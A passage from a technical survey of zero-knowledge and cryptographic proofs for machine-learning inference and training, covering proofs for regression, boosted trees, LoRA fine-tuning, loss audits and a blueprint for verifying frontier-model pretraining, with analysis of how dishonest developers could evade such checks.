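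Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that failed proofs can leak secrets. Whether the two versions agree depends on values inside the model, so a client learns something about those values by seeing which replies the provider fails to prove.

Song proposes a system that leaves the floating-point software unchanged and records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. The prover later proves a random sample of the blocks. For each sampled block, the circuit repeats the calculation from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is correct to within rounding error. Since every check starts from recorded values, rounding errors can't build up from block to block.

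But the guarantee is much weaker. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. In a mode with fewer samples, the prototype took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is still far slower than FlashProve relative to model size.

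### Proofs with approximate arithmetic

Other researchers are trying to build rounding into the proof system itself. This is difficult because sumcheck detects a false polynomial by evaluating it at a random point, which relies on exact arithmetic. A verifier that allows for rounding must accept values close to the correct one, and a false polynomial can be close to the true one over a wide range of points.

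Suppose a prover's claimed sum is too large by 1. In the first round, the prover can send a polynomial whose error at each point t equals t. The errors at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which matches the false claim, so the verifier's check passes. If the verifier then draws t at random between 0 and 1, the error falls to 0.5 on average. After 20 rounds like this, the average error is about one millionth, which the verifier might mistake for rounding error.

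*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by drawing the random numbers from the unit circle, the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. t has size 1 everywhere on the circle, so the prover's error doesn't shrink. Other polynomials can be small near some points of the circle, but not all around it. Bitan and colleagues had already made an approximate version of sumcheck, which Das and colleagues extend to layered circuits, as GKR does for exact arithmetic.

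Das and colleagues' verifier uses two thresholds. It always accepts an honest proof of an output within the smaller distance of the exact result, and it almost always rejects an output beyond the larger one. Neither acceptance nor rejection is guaranteed for outputs in between. They set the permitted error for each step by working backwards from the input layer, so that rounding in the layers below can't mask a large error in the output.

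The method applies to circuits made of additions and multiplications, so a language model's softmax would need a polynomial substitute or a separate proof. Approximate proofs also leave some doubt about which token should come next. If the two best tokens score 5.001 and 5.000 and the proof allows an error of 0.01, the provider could justify either.

### A cheaper check with a weaker guarantee

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the prover's time from minutes to milliseconds by having the verifier check only a tiny part of the computation. The prover puts all the intermediate values into a tree of hashes. The verifier then picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the prover reveals the values along them and proves that they match the tree.

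This resembles the naive version of GKR in the first section, which almost never catches a single false value in a deep circuit. Anchuri and colleagues rely on the fact that a provider who runs a different model gets different values nearly everywhere, so a random path is likely to run into values that don't fit together. They tested the check on ResNet-18, an image network, and on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMa-2. They also tried to fool it, for example by using gradient descent to construct false intermediate values that would pass, but every attempt failed.

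These experiments don't rule out a cleverer attack, whereas a full proof is sound against any attack that doesn't break the underlying cryptography. The method suits an auditor who can check many answers and punish a provider who gets caught. If each check exposed a substituted model 5% of the time, 90 checks would expose it 99% of the time. The method is less suitable for checking a single important answer or catching a provider who changes only a few values.

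### Errors in the proof software

Even a full proof can't be trusted if the circuit leaves out a necessary check. Xue and colleagues report that attackers have used such gaps in working zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions. Ordinary use doesn't reveal these gaps because honest proofs still pass.

Attempts to speed up proofs can introduce new gaps. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that both numbers lie between 0 and 10. A developer can safely remove the range check on either number, because it follows from the equation and the other check. But if the developer removes both, a prover can use x = 1,000 and y = −990. Xue and colleagues' tool looks for such circular reasoning before it removes anything. It reduced proving time by 33.4% on average for circuits from the compilers ZKML and ezkl.

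The tables for non-linear functions also need protection, because a server that supplied its own tables could change the model's answers without changing any committed weights. Solberg therefore has the registry publish a digest of the tables and other constants along with the commitment to the weights.

FlashProve's developers had help from Anthropic's model Claude, whose choices can be hard to audit. They therefore wrote the protocol in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof, and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The release includes a Lean verifier, proved to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so clients would normally use a faster one written in C++. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof. But an attacker would look for a proof on which they disagree,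 so a client with a lot at stake would do better to run the Lean version.

Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the software all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and check that they match the paper's claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about AI-written mathematics, similarly advises readers to test AI-generated Lean code before trusting claims about what it proves.

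No formal proof covers FlashProve's prover. Soundness doesn't depend on the prover being correct, but the secrecy of the weights does, because the prover generates the random numbers that hide them. If a bug made those numbers predictable, every proof would still pass verification, and the provider could leak its weights without noticing.

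## Newer proofs for regression, support-vector and tree models, 2024 to 2026

After zkDL and Kaizen proved the training of neural networks with 10 million weights, several groups returned to much smaller models. Banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, and *ZKBoost* cites studies in which boosted decision trees often beat deep networks on tables of moderate size. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* criticizes most early proofs of training for covering only simple models, because real applications often need deep networks.

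Regression also allows a shortcut that neural networks don't. With the usual penalty on large weights, a regression has exactly one best fit, so a prover can show how close its weights are to that fit without proving the training steps. Tan and colleagues developed this idea in 2025, both to reduce the proving work and because they thought that a proof of every step left the prover too much freedom.

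### Choosing a convenient seed

A proof that covers every training update, like that of Garg and colleagues, shows that the weights follow from the data and the random numbers. A bank that wants its model to reject a particular loan applicant can still train the model with 1,000 different random seeds and pick a run that rejects the applicant. Its proof of that run will be valid because every step was correct.

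Tan and colleagues tried this with logistic regression on five datasets, counting the test cases whose predicted class changed under at least one of 1,000 seeds. They used a loose definition of a confident prediction, which was any probability below 0.45 or above 0.55. The share of confident predictions that changed ranged from 1.5% on heart-disease records to 13.4% and 13.5% on two sets of chess positions. Among borderline predictions, 43% to 49% changed. The bank needs only one seed that flips the applicant's prediction, though no single seed flips all of these cases.

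The attack depends on training that stops well short of the best fit, because the seed would make no difference if every run reached the same best fit. In a separate test on census records, Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models that all came within 0.00001 of the best fit, which is too close for any confident prediction to flip. Longer training would remove most of the problem, but a prover that replays the training has to prove every extra pass.

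Tan and colleagues consider three sources for the seed: the prover, the verifier and a public source of random numbers. A prover that chooses the seed can try many and keep the training run that suits it. It can't do this if the verifier chooses the seed after the prover has committed to the data, as Garg and colleagues allow. But a second verifier has no reason to trust that seed, since the first verifier may have been helping the prover, and using a new seed for each verifier would mean training a new model for each.

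A public source of random numbers can serve all verifiers at once, and ZkAudit uses one to set the order of the training data. But if the source publishes a number every minute, the prover can commit to its data again each minute, train with each new number, and reveal only the attempt it likes. It could try 1,000 seeds in about 17 hours. Computing the seed as a hash of the commitment is worse, because each commitment includes a random string, and the prover can change that string to make 1,000 commitments to the same data at once. To prevent repeated attempts, someone has to register the first commitment and refuse any replacement. Even then, an honest seed would decide some borderline applications by chance.

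### Distance from the best fit

Tan and colleagues leave the seed and the training steps out of the statement being proved. The prover commits to the data and the weights, and proves that the weights are within a certain distance of the best ones. Ligero++ had checked linear regression against the exact equation for the best weights, so it would reject weights from honest training that stopped early. Allowing a tolerance solves that problem, but the verifier then needs a bound on the distance to best weights that nobody has computed.

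The gradient provides one. Regularisation, which developers commonly use to prevent overfitting, adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Without the penalty, the loss of a logistic regression is convex, which means that its slope never falls as one moves in a straight line. The penalty makes the slope rise by a further λ for every unit of distance. With a single weight, the slope is zero at the best fit, so at distance d from it the slope must be at least λd. With many weights, the same reasoning gives

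(∇L(w) − ∇L(w\*)) · (w − w\*) ≥ λ‖w − w\*‖²,

where L is the loss including the penalty, ∇L is its gradient and w\* is the best weight vector. The gradient at w\* is zero, and the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The left side is therefore at most ‖∇L(w)‖ × ‖w − w\*‖, and dividing both sides by ‖w − w\*‖ gives

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

If the gradient has length 0.01 and λ is 0.25, the weights are within 0.04 of the best ones. For an input x of length 1, moving the weights by 0.04 changes their dot product with x by at most 0.04. The sigmoid's output changes by at most a quarter of the change in its input, so the predicted probability shifts by at most 0.01.

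The true distance is usually smaller than the bound, because the loss curves upwards even without the penalty. How much it curves depends on w\*, which is unknown, so the proof uses only λ. The bound is still valid but can be loose. With λ = 0.001, a gradient of 0.01 proves only that the weights are within 10 of the best ones.

Real inputs are also longer than 1. With 44 features, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a typical input has a length of about 6.6. At a distance of 0.01, its probability could shift by 0.017. Tan and colleagues calculate that the shift stays below 0.05 for most inputs in their datasets, which is too small to move a confident prediction across 0.5. For the unusual inputs whose probability could shift by more, only predictions further from 0.5 are safe.

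They also drew 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the best fit, and none of them flipped a confident prediction. The calculated bound is better evidence than this test, because a dishonest prover would move the weights in whichever direction changed the applicant's result most. With 44 features, even the most effective of 1,000 random directions moves a given prediction only about half as far as that direction would.

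The tolerance has to be small because, at a distance of 0.1, random models flipped up to 3.1% of confident predictions and 89% to almost 100% of borderline ones. For borderline applicants, that gives the prover more freedom than choosing among 1,000 seeds.

### Rounding outwards

A prover computes the gradient in fixed-point numbers, and rounding could make the gradient look shorter than it is, so that the proof certifies too small a distance. Tan and colleagues prevent this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound on its true value.

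Suppose one number lies between 1.2 and 1.3 and another between −0.4 and −0.3. The four products of their limits range from −0.52 to −0.36. To keep one decimal place, the circuit rounds the lower limit down to −0.6 and the upper limit up to −0.3. The interval grows a little with each operation but always contains the true value. At the end, the circuit uses the upper limit on the distance.

Tan and colleagues bound the sigmoid with two functions made of straight segments, one that never rises above it and one that never falls below it. They need two because a single approximation would give an interval that misses the true value wherever the approximation is inexact. At an input of 0.5, for example, Garg and colleagues' substitute would give an interval from 1 to 1, which doesn't contain the true value of 0.62.

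For positive inputs the sigmoid bends downwards, so a line joining two of its points lies below the curve between them and a tangent lies above it. At an input of 0.5, for example, the line joining the points at 0 and 2 gives 0.595, the sigmoid gives 0.622, and the tangent at 1 gives 0.633. For negative inputs the joining line lies above the curve and the tangent lies below it. The paper explains this correctly, but its detailed recipe for the upper function repeats the recipe for the lower one, apparently through a copying mistake. A circuit built from that recipe would be unsound, because its "upper" limit would lie below the sigmoid.

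Most of the distance certified in the final proof comes from these approximations. The models for the census data were within 0.00001 of the best fit, but the proof certifies only that they were within 0.0073. Shorter segments would tighten this bound, and the authors estimate that they would add relatively little work.

### Five datasets

Tan and colleagues' proof computes one gradient over the whole dataset, so its size doesn't depend on how long the training took. The verifier has to take part throughout, as in Mystique. The researchers ran the prover and verifier on two cloud machines with 16 cores each. The table gives their results for logistic regression.

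| Dataset | Records | Features | Confident predictions that a seed could flip | Proved distance | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 30,162 | 44 | 3.7% | 0.0073 | 13 min | 4.3 GB |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 51 | 3.3% | 0.0084 | 23 min | 11.7 GB |
| Heart disease | 246,013 | 121 | 1.5% | 0.0081 | 4.9 h | 106 GB |
| Chess 1 | 524,287 | 19 | 13.5% | 0.0077 | 1.7 h | 139 GB |
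| Chess 2 | 1,048,575 | 19 | 13.4% | 0.0080 | 3.4 h | 203 GB |

The check's circuit was up to 246 times smaller than one that replays 1,000 passes through the data when both were Boolean circuits, but only 3.7 to 4.6 times smaller when both were arithmetic circuits. This is probably because the check uses interval arithmetic, which needs many comparisons, and these are easy with bits but hard in a large field. By these figures, the check is at best as large as about 4 replayed passes in a Boolean circuit, and as large as 218 to 270 in an arithmetic one. For a model that trains in 100 passes, an arithmetic circuit that replayed the training would be smaller than one for the check.

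Tan and colleagues also estimate that Garg and colleagues' protocol would take 145 hours for 1,000 passes over a dataset like the heart-disease records, about 30 times as long as theirs. They call the comparison rough, and it is probably too favourable to their own protocol. The 145 hours match 1,000 times the 518-second online phase plus the data checks, but Garg and colleagues measured those times with 1,024 features per record, not the 128 that Tan and colleagues give. Garg and colleagues also used one processor thread instead of 16. However, the estimate leaves out their offline phase, which would add time.

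### Support-vector machines

For a support-vector machine, Tan and colleagues apply the same bound to the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where y is 1 or −1 and b is a constant called the bias. An example adds nothing to this loss if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the gap. The loss is convex, but its slope jumps where y(w·x + b) = 1, and the theorem behind the bound assumes a slope without jumps.

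The bound holds wherever the slope exists, but it can be too loose to be useful. With a single training example of x = 1 and y = 1, no bias, and λ = 0.25, the best weight is 1, exactly where the slope jumps. At a weight of 0.99 the slope is about −0.75, so the bound is 3 although the true distance is 0.01. With thousands of examples, each jump can be a tiny part of the average slope, which may be why the problem did little harm in practice. The proved distances ranged from 0.0072 to 0.061. Compared with a replay, the circuits were up to 370 times smaller with bits and 16 times smaller with field arithmetic.

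The treatment of the bias, b, leaves a more serious gap. The penalty covers only w, and the theorem's proof treats b as a constant. Taken literally, the theorem shows only that w is close to the best choice for the b the prover picked, even if that b rejects too many applicants. Penalising the bias like any other weight would close this gap.

### Choices that remain

The bound requires a convex loss, so it doesn't apply to ordinary neural network training. It also can't replace a proof of every step when the procedure itself matters, as in differentially private training.

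Proving that a model is close to the best fit doesn't show how the prover chose the data. A bank that can't search through seeds could still drop a few records, refit the model and repeat until the applicant is rejected. It could also search through values of λ. Tan and colleagues tried four values from 0.001 to 1 and kept the one that gave the most accurate model. This is normal practice, but a suspicious verifier would want to fix the value or the selection rule beforehand.

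Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, look for a comparable shortcut for neural networks by testing how steady a finished model is. The prover repeatedly uses a public seed to choose a small random batch, nudges the weights in the direction that raises the error on that batch fastest, then updates them using the gradient at that nudged point. At each step it records how sharply the error changes. Large fluctuations suggest that the model will do badly on new data.

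For VGG-11, proving this measurement took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours, or 13.5 years, to prove 150 epochs of training. The measurement flagged overfitted models and models with backdoors that test accuracy had missed. It is evidence about the model's quality but doesn't show how the developer trained it. The theory shows that a stable model's sharpness stays within bounds, but not that every model with steady sharpness is good, so a developer might train a bad model to pass. The method also assumes someone has authenticated the dataset.

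### Private regression on one variable

In *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine Learning*, Ray and El Jazmi proved a differentially private linear regression that predicts a patient's insurance cost from age. They used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a circuit that imitates a small processor. Developers can write an ordinary program for it instead of designing a circuit, but imitating the processor adds proving work.

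With one variable, the slope of the best-fit line is the sum of the products of x and y divided by the sum of the squares of x, with both variables measured from their averages. The program adds random noise to both sums before dividing, and then adds noise to the intercept. The privacy parameter ε is 2, so one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4, compared with 1.73 for Confidential-DPproof.

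The proof covered 60,000 records and took 55 minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. Checking it took 47 seconds. The original dataset had 10,000 records, and the rest were random copies. The processor could handle only 175 records at a time, so Ray and El Jazmi proved 343 separate regressions and had the verifier average their slopes and intercepts.

Splitting the data makes the result noisier. The noise in each sum is typically about 1.5. If ages are spread evenly and rescaled between 0 and 1, the sum of squares is about 5,000 for all the records but only 15 for a block of 175. Averaging cancels much of the extra noise, but the result still has about 18 times as much as a single regression. The average prediction error was about 9,495 with or without the noise. That would be reassuring if age predicted cost well, but if it doesn't, almost any flat line would have a similar error.

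Ray and El Jazmi assume that the customer already has the data. Such a customer could fit the line in well under a second, while the proof takes 47 seconds, so the proof is more useful to outsiders. Outsiders would also need to know that the noise was random, and the paper doesn't explain who chooses it.

Ray and El Jazmi report that Confidential-DPproof's 100-hour proof covers a private logistic regression on features that a deep network had already extracted from the images, but not the training of that network.

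### Whose records?

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is about where training data came from. Its example is a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank can't easily hand the records to an auditor, because European privacy law restricts what it may do with them.

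In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its authorised records beforehand. The company commits to its training data and uses sumcheck to prove each update of a linear or logistic regression. The auditor then learns whether each training record belongs to the bank's set, without seeing the record. This check uses zero-knowledge sets, an older construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian that can prove that an item is or isn't in a committed set. The same check can show that a company used only records it had permission to use.

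With batches of up to 256 records and 23 features, each update takes about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check, and its proof is 80 kilobytes. A run of 1,000 updates would take about 50 minutes to prove. Each membership check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, so checking 30,000 records adds about 600 megabytes and 135 seconds.

The protocol does not yet prove that the training proof and the membership check use the same data. The training proof uses commitments to the columns of the table, while the membership check uses commitments to its rows. A dishonest company could therefore train on stolen records and commit to harmless ones for the membership check. Sharma calls this the most urgent problem to solve. The company could probably also evade the check by slightly altering a value in each stolen record, since the check looks for exact matches.

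### Boosted trees

XGBoost, a widely used program for tabular data, builds decision trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. *ZKBoost* introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of XGBoost training.

A small example with four records shows how a tree grows. Two records have the correct answer 1 and two have 0. If the model starts by giving each a probability p of 0.5, the errors p − y are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. XGBoost also computes p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for each record. For any group of records, G is the sum of the errors, H is the sum of the p(1 − p) values, and the group's score is G²/(H + λ). The gain from splitting a group in two is half the difference between the two parts' total score and the original group's score, minus an optional penalty.

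With λ = 1 and no penalty, a split that separates the 1s from the 0s gives two parts that each score 0.667. The whole group has G = 0 and scores 0, so the gain is 0.667. A split that puts one record of each kind on each side gains nothing. XGBoost picks the split with the largest gain, then splits the parts in the same way.

Repeating this in a proof would take a lot of work, because the circuit would have to sort records into branches without revealing where they went. ZKBoost starts from the finished trees and works upwards:

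1. The prover supplies the leaf that each record reaches, and the circuit checks the comparisons along the path.
2. The circuit adds up the errors and the values of p(1 − p) in each leaf, grouped by feature and by range of values.
3. It adds the sums for two neighbouring leaves to get those for the node above them, and continues to the root.
4. It checks that every split has the largest possible gain and that every leaf has the correct weight.

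Each tree depends on the predictions of the earlier ones, but the prover knows all those predictions once training is over, so it can prove the trees in parallel. Unlike the proof of closeness for regression, this one works only for the exact model that the training procedure produces.

*ZKBoost* notes that the attack of trying many seeds doesn't apply, because its version of XGBoost uses no random numbers. A prover who can choose the depth, number of trees or learning rate could still search for a convenient model, so the verifier has to agree to these settings first.

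The proof also hides the shape of the trees. XGBoost leaves a branch unsplit when no split would help, and the number of such branches could reveal something about the data. ZKBoost adds dummy splits to these branches that send every record to the right, so all trees look equally full.

Comparing gains exposes the proof to an attack. Suppose the field has p = 5 and the circuit reads a number's sign from the first of three bits. The number 1 is written 001, but it equals 6 modulo 5, which is written 110, so a prover could pass off 1 as negative and make a poor split look like the best. ZKBoost prevents this by using a prime that is one less than a power of two. With p = 7, only 0 can be written in two ways, as 000 and 111, and one extra check for zero rules out 111. This comparison is 5.3 times faster than an earlier method on a fast network.

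The tests used 100 trees of depth 5 and a single processor thread. On a fast network, the proof took 19 minutes for 569 breast-cancer records, 22 minutes for 30,000 credit-card customers, and 53 minutes for a larger forest-cover dataset. The number of records has little effect on the time because most of the work is checking the possible splits, which depend on the number of features and nodes. The two sides exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes but needed less than a gigabyte of memory. Ordinary XGBoost trains the credit-card model in 0.22 seconds, so the proof takes about 6,000 times as long. The fixed-point version's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary program's.

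ZKBoost also proves the training of random forests, whose trees don't depend on one another, to allow comparison with earlier work. Proving was 3 to 6 times faster than with Sparrow, a 2024 proof system, on a fast network, and about 2 to 3 times faster on a slower one. But Sparrow produces a zkSNARK that anyone can check later, while ZKBoost convinces only a verifier who takes part. A bank that had to satisfy a regulator, an auditor and a court would need to run the protocol three times.

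## Proofs of training for large language models, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has yet produced a proof of pretraining for a large language model, the long run in which it learns from billions or trillions of tokens. The proofs of training for models this large cover fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further to adapt it to a new task. Fine-tuning runs are short, and a popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a set of numbers that is only a tiny fraction of the model's size.

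### Proving a fine-tuning step

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, called adapters, so the layer uses W + BA. Suppose B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (4, 0, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 0, 5), (8, 0, 10) and (12, 0, 15), so six trainable numbers adjust nine weights. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapters contain 81,920 numbers, 1/320 of the 26 million in W.

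This makes the prover's work easier because one commitment to W can serve the whole run, and only the adapters need a new commitment after each update. It also largely eliminates the truncations that come from updating every weight, which are most of the truncations in ordinary training. The forward pass is as long as before, and the backward pass still has to carry the gradient through the unchanged layers to reach the adapters below. But training can skip the gradients for W, so an update takes about twice as many multiplications as a forward pass instead of three times as many.

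*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, presented the first system to prove LoRA updates. It uses sumcheck for the matrix products and zkLLM's method for the softmax. The backward pass also needs the derivative of the activation function, which the prover looks up in a table. The prover truncates each input to keep the table small.

VeriLoRA proves a simple kind of fine-tuning, in which the adapters change only the matrices that produce attention's values and the updates use plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The equations also lose some of LoRA's advantage, because they compute the gradient for the full matrix and then multiply it by A or B. For the matrix above, that creates 26 million intermediate numbers, which the prover could avoid by multiplying in a different order.

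On an A100 graphics processor, proving one update with a single training example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), a proposal for checking far larger runs, gives about 250 seconds per step. None of these times includes the commitments, which took another 156 seconds for the smaller model and 554 for the larger, bringing the larger model's total to 803 seconds, or more than 13 minutes.

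A developer could reuse commitments to the unchanged weights, but Liao and colleagues say theirs cover intermediate values, which are new at every step. An ordinary update of the 3-billion-parameter model takes 0.89 seconds, so the proof takes 137 times as long without the commitments and 312 times as long with them.

Real updates use more than one example. If the proving time grows in proportion, proving 1,000 updates with 16 examples each would take 46 days for the largest model, not counting the commitments. Checking the proofs would take about 17 hours, because VeriLoRA doesn't merge them. The proofs cover the arithmetic on each batch, but they don't show that the batch came from a particular dataset.

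*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, addresses several of these limits. It covers AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and uses recursion to merge the proofs of single steps into one proof per epoch, and then into one for the whole run. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

The developer also commits to a list of the data sources, with their licences and any preprocessing, and the proof shows that each batch came from that list. Counters enforce quotas, so if a policy allows at most 20% of an epoch's examples to come from one website, for example, a run that exceeds the limit can't produce a valid proof. The developer can choose batches with a public seed, so that anyone can repeat the selection, or keep the selection private. The proof doesn't show that the licences are genuine, so a developer who lists a pirated book as licensed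 can still produce a valid proof.

Proving a step with 2,048 tokens took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take about 5 to 9 hours. The paper's abstract doesn't give the model's size, so these times don't show that the system is faster than VeriLoRA. The fixed-point arithmetic and approximated functions raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

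### Proving the loss instead

zkLLMPoT, the October 2026 system by Liang and colleagues, proves how well a finished model predicts text instead of how the developer trained it. The auditor and the developer proceed in this order:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of performance and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer fixes the circuit and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks test sequences and sends them to the developer.
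4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the result.

The usual measure is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. If it gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08. Other measures need changes only at the end of the circuit. For instance, the auditor could compare the losses on texts about two groups of people, or look for an unusually low loss on a private document, which would suggest the model had memorised it.

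This order stops the developer from training on the auditor's sequences, but the proof doesn't show where the weights came from. A company could commit to a model stolen from a competitor and pass, as could a developer that had trained on data it was not allowed to use. The loss can be good evidence that some adaptation took place, but it can't show which procedure was used. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99.

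They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. These are sums of separate measurements for selected operations, such as matrix products and softmax, on made-up inputs of the right size. For the non-linear operations, they estimated some times from measurements at other sizes. None of the figures is the time for a complete proof of a real model, and all of them leave out the commitment to the weights, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the measured rate, committing to 13 billion parameters would take around half an hour, though a developer needs to do this only once.

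Each figure is for a single sequence of 512 tokens. A reliable estimate of the loss needs many more sequences, and proving 100 at 50 seconds each would take 83 minutes. The paper compares these times with the 882 seconds that Kaizen takes to prove one training update of a much smaller network. That comparison favours zkLLMPoT because zkLLMPoT does not have to prove a backward pass. Proofs of inference are the more relevant comparison, since a proof of the loss is a proof of inference with one extra calculation at the end.

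### A blueprint for pretraining

A proof of the loss would not help a government check whether a rival is keeping to a limit on training. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers agreements that set such limits and assumes a rival who exploits every gap in the checks and complies only where violations are likely to be detected. A zero-knowledge proof would let an inspector check the rival's computations without seeing its weights.

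Rules on AI training currently rely on companies' own reports. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast this self-reporting with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which provide for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system. The researchers argue that states can negotiate a credible agreement on AI only if a way to verify it already exists.

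Their blueprint combines proofs with outside observation. It works in five stages:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the initial weights and a private description of one training step, which includes the order of the floating-point additions.
2. During training, the developer's graphics processors hash six sets of values in every layer at each step. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
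3. A device that the auditor has attached to the cables between machines hashes the traffic.
4. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor reveals a random seed, committed to before training, that selects the steps and values to check.
5. The developer loads the stored weights, reruns the selected calculations and proves that the selected values are correct.

Without the device on the cables, a developer could train one model and publish hashes from another. Suppose a network has two layers, each on its own machine, and the auditor picks one output of the first layer. The developer gives a circuit the inputs and weights that produced this output and proves that they match the published hashes. The circuit recomputes the output, applies the activation function and checks that the result appears in the message to the second machine that the auditor's device recorded. The auditor sees only the hashes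 and the proof.

The circuit checks the floating-point calculation that the graphics processor performed. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent, which a field can store as integers. To multiply 1.5 × 2² by 1.25 × 2³, the circuit multiplies the fractions and adds the exponents, which gives 1.875 × 2⁵, or 60. It then checks the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Freivalds' check can't replace this work, because A(Br) and Cr round differently even when C is correct. The circuit therefore recomputes a random sample of entries, in the same order as the processor.

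They estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Most of that comes from making the processors add numbers in a fixed order. With a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors, they measured a slowdown of 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192. Hashing would add another 0.5% to 1.5% if an optimised program meets their target. Their first version added 1.6% to 3.3%.

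The measurements also cover only one way of dividing a model among processors. Large runs often split each matrix across the processors in a machine as well. The available fixed-order methods for doing this reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, so the blueprint relies on a program that nobody has written.

The auditor's challenges would cost extra. The table shows a sample plan for a run of 100,000 steps, with times for 1,024 graphics processors.

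| What the developer proves | Proving time | Cost of each | Number planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 |
| Six successive layers | 11 min | $360 | 100 |
| All 126 layers, both directions | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 |

The plan would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. However, the largest challenge covers only 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of a training step. Llama 3.1's training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is about 16 trillion tokens, or 156 million per step over 100,000 steps.

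Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all those tokens. By the blueprint's formula, checking the same number of entries for a whole step would cost about $30 million instead of $14,000. The auditor could check only random pieces of the sum, but a developer might then alter a piece that the auditor didn't check.

The developer also has to keep the weights available for challenges. One copy is 810 gigabytes, so storing the copies from the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and storing all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead save occasional copies and rerun the steps in between, but it would then also have to save Adam's running averages.

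### A blueprint without a prototype

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed chips. They have not built the system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. They consider proving backpropagation the greatest risk. zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA have all proved backward passes in fixed-point arithmetic, but nobody has done so in native floating point for a language model of even a million parameters. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a new design.

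Another unsolved problem is how to match the traffic on the cables to the values in the model. The communication software splits and combines values in ways that depend on its settings, and it has no stable public format. Someone also has to build a device that both sides trust and that can hash the traffic at full speed. The blueprint proposes a network card with signed software as a stopgap, though this again requires some trust in the card's manufacturer.

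The base design excludes mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning after pretraining, runs spread over several data centres, and traffic between processors inside one machine. These exclusions cover much of current practice, since DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, are mixtures of experts. The paper treats each as an addition to the protocol. For reinforcement learning, it suggests starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers, so the developer doesn't also have to prove the training of a reward model.

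An honest developer can also fail a challenge, because processors occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. The blueprint estimates roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. If auditors treated each one as fraud, they would accuse honest developers, but excusing them would let a dishonest developer disguise some deliberate changes as hardware errors.

### What random challenges can catch

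If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing every false one is about 10⁻²⁰ when 1% of the entries are false and 1% when only 0.1% are false. A layer's output for 2,048 tokens has 33.5 million entries, and the auditor would miss a single false entry more than 99.98% of the time.

The auditor also has to pick a falsified operation within a step. Suppose each of the 100,000 steps contains 1,000 operations that the auditor might choose. If a developer falsifies most of the operations in 1% of the steps, about 100 of the 10,000 small challenges will land in those steps, and the auditor will almost certainly notice. If the developer falsifies one operation in the entire run, the small challenges have about one chance in 10,000 of hitting it.

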